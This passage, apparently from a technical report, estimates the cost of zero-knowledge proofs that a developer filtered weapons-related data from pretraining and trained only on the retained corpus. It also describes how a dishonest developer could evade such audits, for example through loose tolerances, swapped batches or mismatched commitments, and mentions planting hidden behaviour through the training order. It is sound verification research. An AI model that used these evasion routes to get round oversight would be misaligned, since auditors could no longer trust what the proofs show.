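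The most expensive option is a large model that follows written instructions. The same scaling gives about $140 million per trillion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. The developer must also prove the model's computation on the instructions, which may be as long as the document. But developers rarely run such models over a whole corpus, even without a proof. Li and colleagues estimated that labelling FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of about 1.3 trillion tokens, would cost $46 million at Google's Gemini Flash prices.

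| Filter | Measured quality | Proof for a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | recall 98%, F1 0.61 to 0.73 | $11,000 to $37,000 |
| Linear n-gram classifier | F1 below 0.94 | $19,000 to $62,000 with a small table |
| Small neural classifier | F1 0.94 | $29 million |
| Large prompted model | F1 0.96 | $140 million |

The prices for the two neural filters use the *zkLLMPoT* rate. At FlashProve's rate, even a model with 401 billion parameters would cost about $5 million, but a prover that efficient should make small classifiers cheaper too. The keyword list's F1 score comes from a different test than the other three, so it is not directly comparable with theirs.

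### What the better classifiers achieve

The lower three scores come from *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) on removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. A much smaller fine-tuned model came second, ahead of fastText. They tested the classifiers on synthetic documents that Sonnet had written in answer to weapons-related and ordinary science questions.

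When Chen and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on filtered data, the ranking changed. Adding Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier slightly increased the models' scores on harmful questions, and adding a list of dangerous names brought no consistent benefit. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and they chose the small classifier alone. It reduced accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would get 25%, so the model lost a third of its accuracy above chance. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly.

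The classifier that was hardest to prove added nothing useful, which is good news for proofs. The effect is small, though, and WMDP is an imperfect test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. They removed the questions that models could answer without seeing the question text, and added a second test in which the model does not see the answer options side by side.

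Their results compare a keyword list directly with a keyword list plus ModernBERT. The "final stage" is the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens:

| Filter | Biothreat-proxy score | General score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% | 44.9% |
| Keywords throughout | 29.9% | 55.5% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with ModernBERT added in the final stage | 30.4% | 57.9% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and ModernBERT throughout | 30.5% | 57.4% | 43.9% |

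Adding ModernBERT to the final stage nearly halved the number of documents removed there, and the biothreat score rose by only half a point, which is too little to mean much. Most of the gap in general scores comes from one of the four tests, guessing a passage's last word, on which the models' scores varied by up to seven points. The 1.7-point loss on MMLU, a broad exam-style test that is also part of the general score, is a more plausible sign of damage from the keyword-only filter.

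O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But both studies kept the number of training tokens equal, so neither measured the effect of running out of text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) found that with enough computing power and limited data, using no filter can become the best choice. His models even benefited from documents with their words shuffled. He studied filters for quality rather than danger, but ordinary biology text is surely more useful for training than shuffled words. On a 50-trillion-token corpus, the blocklist would discard about 4.2 trillion tokens. If 11% of those tokens are dangerous, the developer loses about 3.7 trillion harmless ones, which may well cost it more than the proof.

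Biology may also be an easy case for keyword filtering because it has a distinctive vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. A blocklist for deception, for example, would be hard to write.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing a whole document is wasteful when only a few of its sentences are dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge and tried to stop models from learning it. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. It would also miss medical passages in other documents, since 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens.

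They therefore filtered individual tokens. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers would undo each filter, and found a smaller advantage for token filtering. A model with a billion parameters needed 230,000 tokens after token filtering and 100,000 after document filtering, and an attacker could easily supply either amount.

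Token filtering changes the statement to be proved. The classifier now gives a score fᵢ(x) to each token xᵢ of a document x, and the retained version has the tokens

rᵢ = xᵢ if fᵢ(x) < t, and otherwise a "hidden" marker

The retained corpus consists of these edited documents, and the proof must connect each one to the original at the same position in the raw tree. The classifier should use the same tokeniser as the model, because otherwise the developer must also prove how the labels carried over from one set of tokens to the other.

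Rathi and Radford also tested a version that leaves flagged tokens in the text but ignores them when calculating the gradient. A proof of the filter cannot cover this version, because the dangerous text is still in the retained corpus and only the training code skips it. Fortunately, replacing the tokens also made the models more resistant to fine-tuning.

A trillion threshold comparisons add little to the cost of the proof, since the classifier already needs many range checks per token. Losing the savings from a keyword search could add much more. If most documents contain something to remove, the classifier has to score nearly all of them, and the cost is closer to $29 million than to the $2.4 million for keyword-flagged documents alone. A narrower topic than medicine would affect fewer documents.

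A smaller classifier could reduce some of this cost. Rathi and Radford paired two small models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. With a combined 122 million parameters, the pair reached an F1 of 0.88 on medical tokens, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-Large, which is three times as big. A classifier the size of the pair would lower the estimated proving cost for the whole corpus to about $17 million. Both models are also of a type for which provers already exist.

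Some newer safeguards do not fit a filter proof. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi's own method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed documents. This raised the fine-tuning needed to about 20 times that of document filtering. But because the method uses the removed documents in training, the claim "we trained only on the retained corpus" would be false, and the developer would have to prove how it used them.

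### Getting a better filter for less

In distillation, a large model can label examples for training a small classifier, and the developer then has to prove only the small one's computation. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens, used a 32-billion-parameter model to label the training data for a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers to imitate an 8-billion-parameter safety model. The small classifiers matched it on adversarial prompts but did worse on ordinary ones. Good labels seem to be essential. When Rathi and Radford trained a stronger document classifier on a weak one's labels, it did worse than the weak one. The verifier does not need to know where the labels came from, because it can test the committed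 classifier on its own documents.

**Stages.** If the early stages send a share e of the corpus to the classifier, the classifier's proof costs about e × $29 million. The blocklist sends 8.4%, so the proof costs about $2.4 million. Adding a linear classifier in the middle that cleared three-quarters of those documents would reduce this to about $600,000. Li and colleagues used a similar sequence of simple rules, fastText and ModernBERT. However, a dangerous document cleared by an early stage never reaches the later ones. Strict early stages avoid this but discard more. In one test, Li and colleagues' pipeline removed all the passages that were too advanced, but also 65% of the suitable ones.

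Filtering only the final part of training would save money, but Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

**Sampling.** The developer can prove the keyword stage for every document, run the classifier without a proof and commit to its scores. The verifier then picks flagged documents at random, and the developer proves their scores. A trillion tokens contain about 69 million flagged documents. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one false score, the verifier needs the following samples:

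| False scores | Share of flagged documents to prove | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.46% | $11,000 |
| 100 | 4.5% | $110,000 |
| 10 | 37% | $890,000 |

Sampling therefore takes little computation to catch a developer that skipped the classifier or swapped it for another, but it would probably miss one that falsified ten scores. As with the random seed for deduplication, the developer must not control which scores are sampled, so the verifier should supply the randomness after the developer has committed.

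**Testing the quantised filter.** If the filter is defined as its integer version, the proof doesn't have to account for rounding error, but rounding could still make the filter worse. Deep Ignorance's probability threshold of 0.0105 seems to leave little room for error. The developer can avoid calculating a probability by comparing the classifier's raw score with the equivalent threshold, −4.55.

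The published removal rates give a rough idea of how many decisions might flip. In the smaller dataset, 4.96% of documents scored above 0.0105 and 2.02% scored above 0.5. These thresholds correspond to raw scores of −4.55 and 0, so 2.94% of documents lie between them, or about 0.65% per unit of raw score. If rounding moved raw scores by up to ±0.05, about 0.065% of documents would be close enough to flip. The true figure could be higher, because scores probably cluster towards the low end. A developer can measure it by running both versions on a million documents and asking experts to read the ones whose decisions changed.

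### Could a proof requirement weaken filters?

If a rule requires developers to prove their filtering, they might choose worse filters. A short keyword list would satisfy the rule for a few tens of thousands of dollars per trillion tokens, and a developer might see little reason to build anything better. A developer might also keep an outdated classifier because a new one would require new work on the prover.

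But a developer can run a stronger, unproved filter on top of the proved one. If the second filter leaves a smaller corpus R′, then

R′ ⊆ R = { d ∈ D : f(d) < t }

Every document in R′ still passed the proved filter, however good or bad the second filter is. The developer only has to show that each document in R′ came from R, as with deduplication after filtering.

This works only if the second filter removes documents. In Deep Ignorance, ModernBERT instead restores documents that the keyword search flagged. If the classifier is unproved, it could restore any flagged document, so the developer must either prove the classifier or exclude all the flagged documents.

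A looser keyword rule is a possible compromise. The developer could prove that it removed every document with, say, five or more blocklist terms, and then remove more documents with an unproved classifier. The proof would cover only the most obvious material, but the developer would keep more of its harmless text. Regulators could tighten the proved rule as proofs of neural classifiers come to take less computation.

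## Kaizen and the proof of every training step

Proving the filter does not prove the last of the developer's four statements, that every gradient step used only documents from the retained corpus. A proof of training is the most direct way to support that statement. Researchers have built such proofs for networks of about 10 million parameters, but a trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger. For larger models, they have proved only fine-tuning steps that leave most of the weights unchanged.

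### What a training step adds to inference

Scoring a document takes one forward pass through the classifier. A training step also needs a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error, and an update to the weights.

Take a network with two weights, w = 3 and u = 2. It multiplies its input by w, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by u. An input of 2 becomes 6, ReLU keeps the 6 because it is positive, and the output is 12. If the right answer is 10, the error is 2. The developer then has to prove five more facts:

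- The gradient for u is the error times the number that u multiplied, or 2 × 6 = 12.
- The error passed back through u is 2 × 2 = 4.
- ReLU lets the 4 through because its input was positive. Otherwise it would become 0.
- The gradient for w is 4 × 2 = 8.
- With a learning rate of 0.01, u becomes 2 − 0.12 = 1.88 and w becomes 3 − 0.08 = 2.92.

In a real network, these multiplications are matrix products. Almost every product in the forward pass has two counterparts in the backward pass, one that computes the gradient of the weights and one that passes the error back to the previous layer. A training step therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and sumcheck can verify all of these products.

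The other functions need their own backward rules. For ReLU, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has the developer supply the sign of each number. That sign determines both whether the forward pass keeps the number and whether the backward pass keeps the error.

The proof must also show that each step after the first starts from the weights the previous step produced, and that the last step produces the weights of the finished model. Otherwise, a developer could prove a million correct but unrelated steps and release a different model.

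### How recursion keeps the proof short

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), introduced Kaizen, a system that proves each gradient-descent step with sumcheck and uses recursion to combine the proofs. The simplest approach would be to give the verifier a separate proof for every step, but the verifier would then have a million proofs to check.

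Recursion works because checking a proof is itself a short computation. The developer can write the checking procedure as a circuit and prove that it accepted. Let C₀ be the commitment to the starting weights, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ the commitments after each of the first three steps. The developer produces three proofs:

1. π₁ proves that a correct step leads from C₀ to C₁.
2. π₂ proves that a correct step leads from C₁ to C₂, and that the developer has a π₁ that passes the check.
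3. π₃ proves that a correct step leads from C₂ to C₃, and that the developer has a π₂ that passes the check.

The verifier needs only π₃. If it is valid, the third step was correct and a valid π₂ exists, so the second step was correct and a valid π₁ exists, and so on back to C₀. Each proof covers one training step and one check of the previous proof, so the millionth proof is no longer than the third. The developer can delete the old proofs and does not have to decide in advance how many steps to run.

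Cryptographers call this incrementally verifiable computation. Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, define it with a function F that is applied over and over:

zₖ₊₁ = F(zₖ, ωₖ)

In training, zₖ is the state after k steps, F is the training step and ωₖ is the private batch of data.

Proving that the previous proof passed verification adds work to every step. Much of this work comes from verifying the openings of polynomial commitments, which takes few operations on an ordinary processor but many constraints in a circuit. Kaizen reduces this work by using commitments whose openings can be aggregated. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen was 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs and used at least 224 times less memory.

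Folding avoids checking a full proof at every step. *VeriSBOM* (2026) describes how Nova, the first folding scheme, combines two statements into one. Suppose a developer claims that y = 3x holds for two secret pairs, (5, 15) and (7, 21). The verifier picks a random number, say 4, and the developer adds four times the second pair to the first, which gives (33, 99). Since 99 = 3 × 33, the combined pair passes. If either original pair were wrong, the combined pair would fail for all but at most one choice of random number. When a statement multiplies secret values together, folding leaves an extra term that the developer must also commit to, but the principle is the same. Because each new step can be folded into the previous result, the developer has only one combined statement left to prove after a million steps.

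### Kaizen's results

Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. Their February 2024 preprint reported that proving one training step took 22 minutes and produced a 1.36 MB proof, which took 103 milliseconds to check. In the published version, the proving time fell to about 15 minutes, while the proof grew to about 1.6 MB and the checking time to about 130 milliseconds. *zkLLMPoT* lists another 218 seconds for commitments.

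CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, has 50,000 training images, or 3,125 batches of 16. At 15 minutes per batch, proving a single pass through the collection would take about 33 days. Ordinary training makes dozens of passes, and without proofs each takes less than a minute on a modern GPU.

Recursion reduces the verifier's work but not the developer's. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the work of proving an entire run grows in proportion to the number of steps. Some newer methods therefore prove properties of the finished model instead.

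### Earlier and later systems

Garg and colleagues formulated the idea of a proof of training a year before Kaizen, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). They proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Work that depended only on the data took nearly an hour, and the part of the proof that depended on the model then took under 10 minutes. The proof was under 350 MB. The dataset was a realistic size, but the model had only about a thousand weights.

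zkDL's headline result is much faster than Kaizen's. It proved a training update for a 10-million-parameter network in 0.84 seconds on an A100, with batches of 64. But that figure is an average over at least 16 steps proved together. A step proved alone took 6.2 seconds, and 49 seconds if the proof followed the layers in order. Proving more than 16 steps together brought no further gain in speed because the GPU ran out of memory.

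The networks also differ. zkDL's perceptron uses each weight once per example, while VGG-11 slides its weights across the image and uses many of them hundreds of times. On 32-by-32-pixel images, VGG-11 needs roughly 15 times as many multiplications per example as the perceptron.

The larger difference is that zkDL has no recursion, so the verifier's work grows with the length of the run. When Sun and colleagues combined 1,024 steps, checking still took 0.19 seconds per step. At that rate, a million steps would take the verifier 53 hours, compared with a fraction of a second for Kaizen.

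Newer systems have made recursive proofs faster and smaller. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proved full training steps for a recurrent network, an older type of language model that reads text in sequence. Each step took 70.1 seconds to prove for a model with 12 million parameters. The final proof was 165 kB and took 20 milliseconds to check, however long the training run.

VeriDP, published in 2026, covers training that limits each example's influence and adds random noise to protect privacy. Its proofs are 3 to 4 kB and take 2 to 5 milliseconds to check. Xia and colleagues report proving times of 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example on one processor core, for models of up to 11.2 million parameters. At 8.5 seconds each, proving a batch of 1,000 examples would take more than two hours.

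### Fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters

*VeriLoRA*, which Liao, Wang and colleagues presented in February 2026, proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only when they are trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The system was earlier called zkLoRA.

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, the addition might be the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Training changes only the 65,536 weights in these two matrices, so the developer commits to the large matrix once and never has to prove a gradient or an update for it.

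VeriLoRA took 122 to 249 seconds per step on one A100, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the frozen weights took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues put the overhead at about 1,000 times the ordinary step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for a similar system on more powerful hardware. It estimates that training only adapters reduces the number of constraints about tenfold.

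Pretraining changes every weight, so it cannot use this shortcut. None of these systems has proved a training step that changes every weight of a large language model.

### What a frontier run would cost

zkDL allows a fairly clean estimate of overhead because the proof and the training can run on the same chip. A training step takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per example, so its network needs

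6 × 10 million × 64 ≈ 3.8 billion operations

An A100 can perform up to 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so it would need at least 0.2 milliseconds for the training step without a proof. The proof took 0.84 seconds, about 4,000 times as long. But small networks don't use a GPU's full capacity, and if the ordinary step took a millisecond, the ratio would be closer to 800.

The earlier example of a frontier run cost $500 million and used 50 trillion tokens. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 250 million GPU-hours. The table assumes that overhead stays the same as models grow, and that proving uses GPUs at the same price:

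| Overhead | Basis | Cost of the proof | GPUs needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 to 95 | Sable and FlashProve, for inference only | $20 billion to $48 billion | 1.2 million to 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | VeriLoRA | $500 billion | 29 million |
| 4,000 | zkDL, against the chip's top speed | $2 trillion | 114 million |

The first row is a research target, since nobody has built a training prover with that overhead. It is somewhat plausible, because most of the extra work in training consists of matrix products, which proof systems handle well. But Sable's overhead is relative to running an integer model. Frontier training uses faster low-precision arithmetic, so the same prover would have a higher overhead relative to a real run.

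The second row could be too low because LoRA avoids much of the work, or too high because VeriLoRA is older and slower than the best inference provers of late 2026. Even the first row is at least 40 times the cost of the training run. *zkLLMPoT* describes proving every backward pass of a large language model as impractical with current techniques, and Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent governance analyses reached the same conclusion about frontier training.

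### Sequential steps

Training steps must run in order, since each starts from the weights the previous one produced, but the developer can prove them in parallel. Once training is over, the developer knows the weights at every point, so it can prove step 500,000 before step 499,999 and merge neighbouring proofs in pairs. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. Its proof takes the finished trees as given and checks them in parallel.

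The difficulty is storage. A trillion weights, with two more numbers per weight for the optimiser, take up 12 terabytes at four bytes per number. If each batch has 50 million tokens, the run has a million steps, and saving the state after each one would take 12 exabytes. The developer could save every thousandth state, which needs 12 petabytes, and rerun the steps in between when it proves them. That would roughly double the compute used for training, which is a small addition compared with the compute for the proof, but it works only if the rerun gives exactly the same weights.

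### Optimiser state

Kaizen proves plain gradient descent, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient from each weight. Developers of language models usually use AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight w. One, m, follows the gradient g, and the other, v, follows its square. Leaving out some small corrections, a typical update is:

- m′ = 0.9m + 0.1g
- v′ = 0.95v + 0.05g²
- w′ = w − η × m′ / √v′, where η is the learning rate

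The developer must commit to m and v as well as to the weights. If it could choose m freely at each step, it could change the weights however it liked, regardless of the data.

The averages also contain very small numbers. A gradient of 0.0001 has a square of 0.00000001, but the smallest positive number at zkLLM's scale of 2¹⁶ is about 0.000015, so the square would round to zero and the update could divide by zero. The optimiser therefore needs a finer scale, which means larger integers and wider range checks.

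Proving the update itself is more manageable, because all the tokens in a batch share it. Xia and colleagues cite a time of 463 seconds for a server processor to commit to about 268 million numbers and prove an opening. At that speed, and at $1 per server-hour, committing to three trillion numbers at each of a million steps would cost about $1.4 billion. That is more than the training run costs but a small part of the totals in the table.

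### Rounding

A filter can run in integers, but using integers for training would mean pretraining the whole model with them. zkDL used 32-bit integers, whereas frontier developers train in 8-bit and 16-bit floating point because their chips run those formats fastest. Melissaris and colleagues found that their integer version of XGBoost stayed within 1% of the usual accuracy, but that is weak evidence about a language model trained for a million steps.

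If the developer trains in floating point instead, Melissaris and colleagues note, the verifier has no unique record of training to check against.

Allowing a small tolerance would let a dishonest developer cheat. If every weight could be off by 1/65,536 at each step, the developer could push a weight by that amount in the same direction every time. After a million steps, the weight would have moved by about 15, far more than the size of a typical weight. The alternative is to prove the floating-point operations exactly, including the order in which the chips added the numbers.

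Integer arithmetic also needs safeguards, because a dishonest developer can make a sum so large that it wraps around the field and produces the answer they want. Melissaris and colleagues prevent this with range checks throughout their proof, and they warn that the weakness affects machine-learning proofs in general.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many frontier models contain groups of smaller networks called experts. In each layer, a router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If it picks 8 out of 256, the developer has to prove that none of the other 248 scored higher than the lowest of the eight.

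FlashProve already proves inference for a model of this type, so the forward pass is feasible. Training must also send the gradients back to the same experts. Some training methods limit how many tokens an expert can take, so how one token is treated depends on the rest of the batch. The number of tokens per expert also changes from step to step. The developer must either reveal those numbers or pad every expert's table to a fixed size, which wastes computation.

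Routing also makes rounding a bigger problem. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to the other expert. The token then passes through different weights, which changes the result by more than a small tolerance can cover.

### Thousands of chips

Frontier developers split each batch, and usually the model as well, across thousands of chips. The chips compute partial gradients and add them together. The proof has to cover each chip's computation and the addition.

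zkDL's commitments help with the addition, because multiplying the commitments to two gradients gives a commitment to their sum. Each machine could commit to its own partial gradient, and anyone could compute the commitment to the total. The hash-based commitments in FlashProve and Sable do not have this property, so a faster prover of that kind would need an extra proof that the sum was correct.

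Memory is another constraint. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model involves allocating about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80 GB card only because the prover handles one layer at a time. A frontier step has many more parameters and tens of millions of tokens, so the developer would have to divide the proof among many machines and commit to the values that pass between them.

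Long training runs rarely go to plan. Chips fail, and engineers sometimes return to a saved state, skip a batch or change the learning rate. Abandoned steps need no proof, since the chain of proofs only has to cover the path to the final weights. But the stated algorithm must allow for such changes, and the developer should have to record each one publicly. Otherwise the developer could secretly try several continuations, keep the one it preferred, and still have a valid proof for every step.

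## Proving that training batches came only from the retained corpus

A proof of training such as Kaizen's shows that each gradient step used data the developer had committed to, but not that this data had passed a filter. The developer must also show that every document in every batch belongs to the retained corpus R, whose Merkle root comes from the filter proof. For a large model, this membership check probably takes less than 1% of the computation needed to prove the gradient step. The harder problem is ensuring that the documents in the membership proof are the ones used to update the weights.

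### Public and private sampling

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (October 2025) describes this link in the most detail. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the starting weights, the Merkle root of the training examples and a hash of a manifest. Each leaf of the tree combines an example with its source, licence and a hash of the code that prepared it. The manifest lists the training settings, the sampling rule and the filters that the developer says it applied. The scheme does not prove those filters ran, so a developer with a filter proof should use the Merkle root of R as the root of its training examples.

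A sampler then chooses the examples for each batch. In public mode, the developer and verifier both feed a shared seed and the step number into a pseudorandom generator, which returns a list of positions in the tree. For the eight-document corpus, the seed might give positions 2 and 5 at step 7. The developer supplies the Merkle paths for d₂ and d₅ and proves that step 7 used documents with the hashes at those positions. The verifier learns the positions but not the text.

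In private mode, the developer keeps the positions secret too. It proves that it knows documents, positions and paths that lead to the published root, and that the training step used those documents.

Public mode can reveal which documents the filter removed if the retained tree has gaps. If position 3 is empty and the seed picks it, the training software has to skip it, and the verifier learns that the filter removed d₃. To prevent this, the developer would have to use private mode or close the gaps before training.

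As with deduplication, the developer must not choose the generator's seed alone. In private mode, only the developer knows this starting number, so the verifier cannot tell whether it was chosen at random. The developer could instead commit to a secret number before the verifier publishes one of its own, and the generator would use both.

The design also enforces quotas. Each step adds to hidden counters for categories such as medicine or finance, and a proof for each epoch (one pass through the data) shows that no counter exceeded its limit. A limit of zero would exclude a category, much as a hazard filter does. But the categories come from the developer's labels, so the quotas are reliable only if those labels are accurate.

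### How far to trust the reported figures

With the smaller of two main adapter sizes and sequences of 2,048 tokens, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports these results:

| | Public sampling | Private sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove a step | 16.8 seconds | 17.9 seconds |
| Size of a step's proof | 220 kB | 238 kB |

Checking the proof of one step takes 7.6 milliseconds. Merging 10,000 step proofs takes 8.7 minutes on four GPUs and produces a 4.1 MB proof that takes 181 milliseconds to check. An attacker who used the proofs to guess whether an example had been in a hidden batch did no better than chance.

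These figures are hard to assess because the paper does not identify the base model, its size or the proof library, and does not link to any code. If each proof covers the stated batch of 64 sequences, the system proves about 7,800 tokens per second on at most four GPUs. That is at least 1,950 per GPU, about 18 times FlashProve's rate, even though FlashProve proves only inference. The paper also says that a step needs a few million constraints at moderate lengths, but a single attention head has 4.2 million scores for one 2,048-token sequence. Either the model was tiny or the proofs left out much of the computation.

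Other numbers are also inconsistent. The main dataset's 200,000 examples make 3,125 batches of 64, but the epoch proofs cover 10,000 steps. The quotas add up to only 15,600 examples per epoch, so they presumably applied to a smaller test set. The design is useful, but its timings need independent replication.

### Membership for a batch of 1,000

We can estimate the computation for the membership check without relying on that paper. Suppose a batch has 1,000 sequences, each a whole document of 1,220 tokens, and the corpus has a billion documents. Each document needs a path of 30 hashes, so the batch needs 30,000. The proof must also hash the documents themselves, about 4.9 kB each, to connect the text to the leaves.

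At the speed PSE measured for Binius, each hash on a path takes about 6 milliseconds to prove. For the gradient step, the estimate takes FlashProve's 111 tokens per second and assumes that training needs three times the work of inference:

| Work for one batch | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proving 30,000 path hashes | 3 minutes on a server | $0.05 |
| Proving the hashes of 1,000 documents | 4 minutes on a server | $0.07 |
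| Proving the gradient step | 9 GPU-hours | $18 |

The last row is optimistic because nobody has built a training prover that fast. It also assumes a model that uses 16 billion parameters per token, and a larger model would widen the gap. The figures in the membership rows are probably too high, since a hash function designed for proofs, such as Poseidon, would reduce them. The extra 1.1 seconds for private sampling in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* would imply about 1 millisecond per path hash, or 30 seconds for the batch.

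At these rates, proving membership for a training run of 50 trillion tokens would cost roughly $5 million, or 1% of the run's $500 million cost. The verifier could reduce this by requesting membership proofs only for batches it picks at random.

Public sampling removes only the path hashes from the proof, because the verifier can check those itself in a fraction of a second. The developer still has to hash the documents inside the proof.

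### The same batch in both proofs

Suppose a developer trains a model on a hidden folder of dangerous documents. At every step, the developer also draws a batch from the retained corpus R, proves that each document in the batch belongs to R, and then discards the batch without training on it. All the membership proofs are valid, but the verifier learns nothing from them about the data used for training.

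Adding a separate proof of the gradient step does not solve the problem. The verifier would then know that some batch came from R and that some batch produced the new weights, but these could be different batches. A single statement has to cover both. For published commitments Cₜ and Cₜ₊₁ to the weights before and after step t, the developer must prove that there is a batch B such that:

- every document in B has a valid path to the root of R
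- training on B turns the weights in Cₜ into the weights in Cₜ₊₁.

The developer can still produce two proofs if both use the same commitment to B.

Loose tolerances can break this link again. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a check that accepts an updated weight if it is close enough to the exact answer. The allowed error includes the error in softmax, which is 0.003 by default. AdamW typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, and 0.0001 is a common rate for this kind of fine-tuning. If the software follows that description, the tolerance is about 30 times the size of the update. A developer could then present a clean batch but apply the update from a hidden one, and the proof would still pass.

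Sharma (2026) considers a different version of the problem in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. In the thesis's hypothetical scenario, a bank suspects a company of training a model on stolen customer records and wants an auditor to find out which of the company's training records came from the bank, without either side revealing its data.

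The bank commits to its records with a zero-knowledge set, which lets it prove that a record is present or absent. The set is a tree with 2¹²⁸ leaves, and each record's key determines its leaf. The bank builds only the branches that contain records. It ends every other branch with a commitment that it can later open to any value. To prove that a record is absent, the bank extends an empty branch down to the leaf for that record's key and shows that nothing is there. It cannot do this where a record exists, because the commitments on those branches are binding.

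The company publishes a 48-byte commitment to each training record. The same record always produces the same 48 bytes, so the commitment also serves as the record's lookup key in the bank's set. The bank produces a proof for each key, and the auditor checks it without seeing the record. For a data filter, the retained corpus R would replace the bank's set, and every key would have to be present in R.

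A government could also use the method to prove that none of the developer's keys appear on a secret list of dangerous documents. But changing one word of a document would change its key, so the proof would miss an edited copy. And if the same document always had the same key, anyone could check whether a public web page was on the developer's list. The usual remedy is to include a secret random number when computing each key, but then the government and the developer would have different keys for the same document. A developer proving its own filter can avoid this mismatch by using the same random numbers in both places.

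Sharma combined these sets with a proof of gradient descent for linear and logistic regression. The proof multiplies each record's contribution to the gradient by 1 if the record is in the batch and by 0 otherwise. These multipliers are secret, so the proof hides which records are in the batch while showing that they came from the committed data. It does not need Merkle paths.

A company could train on unauthorised records without the auditor noticing, because the training proof and the membership proof use different commitments. The training proof uses one commitment for each column of the data table, such as age, while the membership proof uses one for each row. For example, if the authorised records are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the company could publish honest row commitments but commit to the columns (9, 3) and (2, 4). It would then train on the record (9, 2), while the auditor would check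 (1, 2).

Sharma states that the protocol assumes the two sets of commitments match, and calls removing this assumption the top priority for future work. The proposed fix is to compare the commitments at a random point, much like the earlier check of a matrix product. With row weights 2 and 3 and column weights 5 and 7, the rows in this example combine to 167 and the columns to 247, and the mismatch exposes the fraud.

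The auditor's algorithm also appears not to check that the secret multipliers are 0 or 1. With other values, a company could weight the records to produce almost any gradient it wanted. The constraint b × (b − 1) = 0 from the toy filter would rule this out.

In tests on credit-card data, a membership proof was 20 kB and took about 4.5 milliseconds to check, regardless of the set's size. The auditor correctly sorted 4,096 training records at every mixture of bank and other data, though the tests included no forged proofs. Proving one training step took about 3 seconds with 256 records and 23 features. That time grows with the size of the whole dataset, because even records outside the batch have a multiplier. At that rate, proving one step of this very simple model on a billion records would take more than four months, so a pretraining corpus needs Merkle paths or something similar.

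### Running the hazard classifier after training

Linking the data to the weights also lets a verifier ask new questions after training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that it trained the model on committed data. The developer sorts its commitments and takes the training order from a public source of randomness, because someone who controls the order can plant hidden behaviour in a model even with clean data. After training, an auditor can send any function of the data and weights, and the developer publishes the result with a proof that it ran the function on the same data and weights as in the training proof.

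A hazard classifier f with threshold t fits this format:

F(R) = the number of documents d in R with f(d) ≥ t

If the result is 0, every document used in training scored below t. This is the weaker form of the filter claim, so it needs no proof about the raw corpus.

Choosing the classifier after training prevents a developer from rewording dangerous documents to get past it. If someone builds a better classifier two years later, the verifier can run it on the old data, as long as the developer has kept that data. But the verifier finds dangerous documents only after the model has learned from them, and each new classifier requires another computationally intensive proof over the corpus.

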